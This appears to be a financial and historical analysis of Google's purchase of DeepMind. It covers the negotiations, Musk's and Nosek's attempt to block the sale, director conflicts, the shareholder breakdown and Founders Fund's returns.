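DeepMind's accounts suggest that it had nearly £32 million left at the end of 2013, so it could have carried on alone for almost five years at that year's rate of loss. It had issued 2.4 million new shares in December 2013, although Phillips (2026) writes in *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* that the company was at an impasse the next month because its investors had let it down.

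£32 million would not have paid for the laboratory Hassabis wanted. In 2015, under Google, DeepMind spent £44.3 million on staff, according to the accounts cited by Pulse. That was more than the £41.4 million in total it had raised from investors as an independent company.

### The price and the conditions

Google based its first offer on a price per engineer, a common way to value a young company with good staff and no sales. The founders asked for about twice as much. Google had set a precedent by recently paying $44 million for Hinton and his two students, or nearly $15 million each. DeepMind had fewer than 100 employees, so even the $650 million that Google reportedly paid in the end came to perhaps $7 million or $8 million per employee.

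Suleyman later admitted he had cited DeepMind's billionaire backers as leverage in these talks, although they "didn't really have our backs". Wealthy investors help a company negotiate a sale because the buyer has to consider that the company could stay independent. Thiel's firm had already refused to lead a funding round, but Google may not have known that.

Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did, while Millicosm reports only that Facebook offered more money. The difference matters for Founders Fund because it would have received about 27 cents of every extra dollar paid for the company's shares, but nothing from a bonus paid to the founders for joining Facebook.

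Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down. According to Millicosm, he did so because Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Metz and colleagues emphasize the two conditions that Google accepted and Facebook would not: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI.

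Those conditions came from Hassabis and his co-founders. Metz and colleagues say that the founders insisted on the board. Isaacson writes only that Page agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member, and because this comes straight after his description of Musk's attempt to stop the sale, readers could infer that the council was Musk's idea. The board first met at SpaceX in August 2015 and, by Isaacson's account, never met again.

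### Musk and Nosek try to stop the sale

At least one DeepMind director, Nosek, opposed the sale to Google. Isaacson writes that Musk was dismayed to hear of Google's plan at the end of 2013, and that he and Nosek tried to put together financing to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, the two men talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour from an upstairs closet. Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI. Isaacson introduces Nosek only as Musk's friend, and does not mention that he sat on DeepMind's board or that his firm was the company's largest shareholder.

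Isaacson traces Musk's alarm to an argument with Page at Musk's birthday party in 2013, when Page called him a "specist" for favoring humans over machines. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place that argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, a year and a half after the sale. If they are right, the argument cannot explain the bid. Musk may still have distrusted Page by 2013, since Isaacson also describes him repeatedly raising the dangers of AI on late nights at Page's house.

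It is unclear how far Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind got. Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023) says it never reached DeepMind's board. Millicosm says DeepMind rejected him, but adds that Mallaby's book gives little explanation. Both accounts could be right if Hassabis said no before Musk made a formal offer. Phillips adds that Musk proposed an alternative through Tesla and SpaceX, but names no source, and Isaacson doesn't mention such a proposal.

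If Musk and Nosek had had to match a price of $650 million, they would have needed about $450 million to buy out everyone except Musk and Founders Fund. If the founders had also kept their shares, the buyout would have required about $250 million, with DeepMind's future costs still to pay. Millicosm doubts that Musk could have raised enough without Thiel, whose partners had recently balked at $10 million.

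Founders Fund itself seems to have accepted the sale to Google. Companies House received a resolution changing DeepMind's articles on 23 January 2014, the day before Google's directors took over. If votes were proportional to shares, the fund could have blocked the resolution. The fund also sold its shares. Google needed the fund's agreement to buy the whole company, unless DeepMind had a rule, common in venture-backed companies, that lets a majority force the remaining shareholders to sell.

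### The evidence from Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015, has made public many private emails and hours of testimony about Hassabis, but published accounts of this material don't mention the 2013 bid. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk, the first witness, presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety. According to The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, he testified that a conversation with Page had inspired him to found OpenAI because, by his account, Page shrugged at the idea of AI wiping out humanity.

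That supports the motive Isaacson gives him, but Musk described it more than twelve years later, in a lawsuit where his motives were in dispute. The emails are better evidence because he wrote them closer to the sale, though those in The Verge's account begin two years after it, in January 2016. In one from that February, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

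By then Musk was afraid of Hassabis as well as Page. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the first question he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil. Yet in 2013, Musk had been trying to keep Hassabis independent. The emails show how strongly Musk felt about DeepMind once Google owned it, but Isaacson remains the main source for the bid and Nosek's part in it.

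### A director on both sides

Nosek was helping a friend look for money to prevent the sale, although he was a director of the company negotiating it and a partner in a firm that would make well over $100 million if it went through. He probably stood to gain personally too, from his share of the fund's profit and from any money he had in the Principals Fund.

British law does not forbid a director from helping a second bidder. A rival offer can push up the price, and Nosek could honestly have believed that DeepMind would do better outside Google. But he had to disclose any interest of his own in the bid, and he had to keep confidential information, such as Google's price, from Musk unless the company agreed to share it. Buyers often make a company promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a few weeks. If DeepMind had made Google such a promise, even the Skype call might have broken it.

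No published source accuses Nosek of breaking any of these rules. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was on the call, so he knew what Nosek was doing, though the other directors may not have. Isaacson does not say who told Musk about Google's plan. It could have been Nosek, but Musk was also a shareholder in DeepMind and a friend of Page.

Nosek also had to consider Founders Fund's outside investors, who presumably wanted the highest price. A bid from Musk would have helped them if it beat Google's or pushed Google to pay more. A lower bid would have cost them money, unless they were happy to keep their shares and wait. The price of Musk's bid has never been made public.

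### Who owned DeepMind at the sale

Pulse took each owner's share count from DeepMind's annual return. The values below assume that Google paid $650 million in total, at the same price per share.

| Shareholder | Shares | Share of company | Value at $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founders Fund** | **4,490,487** | **27.4%** | **$178 million** |
| Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million |
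| Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million |
| Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million |
| **Three founders together** | **5,039,683** | **30.7%** | **$200 million** |
| Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20 million |
| Everybody else | 6,371,137 | 38.8% | $252 million |
| **Whole company** | **16,406,358** | **100%** | **$650 million** |

Thiel's firm owned more shares than each of the three founders, but about 549,000 fewer than the three combined. Pulse's article says the firm owned more than "all three", which is correct only if the founders are counted separately. The article also notes that the founders may have had options on top of their shares, which would have increased their combined lead.

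### Did every share fetch the same price?

If every share had sold for the same price, a $650 million sale would have brought $39.62 a share, or about £24. Hassabis would then have received $136.1 million for his shares, which matches the $136 million that Blockworks, summarizing Mallaby's book, says he made. The match may not be independent confirmation, because Mallaby may have calculated his figure by multiplying Hassabis's percentage by the sale price. Blockworks says the sale "netted" Hassabis this amount, but it matches the value of his shares before tax.

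The assumption of an equal split is still reasonable. The main alternative is that some investors had the right to get their money back first and then also share in the rest. If every investor had that right, about $68 million would have gone to repaying them, leaving about $35.50 per share. Founders Fund would have received between $172 million and $177 million, only slightly less than under an equal split, because its repayment would have made up for most of the lower payout per share. Hassabis would have received only $122 million.

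DeepMind changed its share rights in December 2013, but the timing suggests the change was related to that month's share issue. A bigger uncertainty is whether the whole reported price went to shareholders. Companies that buy research teams often set money aside to keep the staff from leaving, and journalists sometimes include this money in the price. Any such money would have gone to DeepMind's researchers, not the fund.

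### What the fund earned

Google did not announce a price. The Verge gives a range of $400 million to $650 million, Business Insider and Thier's *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (2023) give $500 million, and Pulse gives $600 million. The most thorough investigations, by Metz and colleagues and by Mallaby, both give $650 million. Some of the variation may come from confusing pounds with dollars, because £400 million was worth about $660 million in January 2014.

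The next table shows what Founders Fund's return would have been at each price. The multiples are gross. The last column uses the estimate of $13 million to $18 million for everything the fund spent on DeepMind.

| Price of DeepMind | Fund's proceeds | Proceeds from first-round shares | Multiple on first round | Multiple on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $110 million | $60 million | 26 | 6 to 8 |
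| $500 million | $137 million | $75 million | 33 | 8 to 11 |
| $600 million | $164 million | $90 million | 39 | 9 to 13 |
| $650 million | $178 million | $98 million | 43 | 10 to 14 |

The first-round shares, bought for $2.3 million, returned 43 times their cost in about three years, which means their value more than tripled each year on average. The shares the fund bought later brought in about $80 million, or between five and seven times their estimated cost. Most venture investors would be very happy with that return, but it lowers the multiple on the whole investment to between 10 and 14.

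The true return could be lower still. Isaacson says that Musk put $5 million into DeepMind. For 505,051 shares, that works out at $9.90 each, or about £6.30, well above the 2013 average of about £5. If Founders Fund bought all its additional shares at Musk's price, it spent about $22 million in total and made eight times its money. But Isaacson's figure may be imprecise. £2.5 million would have bought exactly 505,051 shares at £4.95 each, and that price fits DeepMind's accounts much better.

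The partners who thought DeepMind had become too expensive gave up a profit of around $40 million by withdrawing the $10 million. Within a year, Google would have paid about $50 million for the shares that money would have bought. The partners could not have known that Google would pay nearly five times as much, but they might have guessed that somebody would, since Google and Facebook were already interested.

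### DeepMind's place in Founders Fund III

Founders Fund III, the firm's 2010 fund, had $250 million to invest and has returned 15.2 times that amount, according to figures from Gabriele's history of the firm that ChainCatcher reposted. That would be $3.8 billion, of which DeepMind can account for only a small part.

The fund's first-round shares, which cost about $1.7 million, were worth $71 million at the sale. If Founders Fund split the later purchases among its vehicles in the same way as the first, Founders Fund III received about $130 million in total. The firm may instead have made some of those purchases through its $625 million fund of 2011, in which case Founders Fund III would have received less. The sale therefore brought in between 29% and 52% of Founders Fund III's original size, but only about 2% to 3% of its reported total return.

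Those returns need some care because a venture firm counts the estimated value of shares it has not yet sold. Marinova (2019), in *Term Sheet*, repeats Wall Street Journal figures from late 2018 that are far lower for the neighboring funds. The 2007 fund had then grown a little more than eightfold, compared with 26.5 times in ChainCatcher's later figures, and the 2011 fund had grown 4.6 times, compared with 15. The two sets could both be right, since companies such as SpaceX became much more valuable in between. Marinova gives no figure for the 2010 fund, so its 15.2 times can't be checked in the same way. The DeepMind return was cash rather than an estimated value, and it arrived only about four years into the fund's life.

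The firm made far more money from companies with lower multiples. Gabriele puts its return on Palantir, the data analysis company Thiel co-founded, at 18.5 times, less than half the multiple on DeepMind's first-round shares. But the Palantir investment had paid out $3.1 billion, more than seventeen times what the firm received for its whole stake in DeepMind. Founders Fund III had put less than 1% of its money into DeepMind's first round, so even a multiple of 43 could not raise the fund's overall return much.
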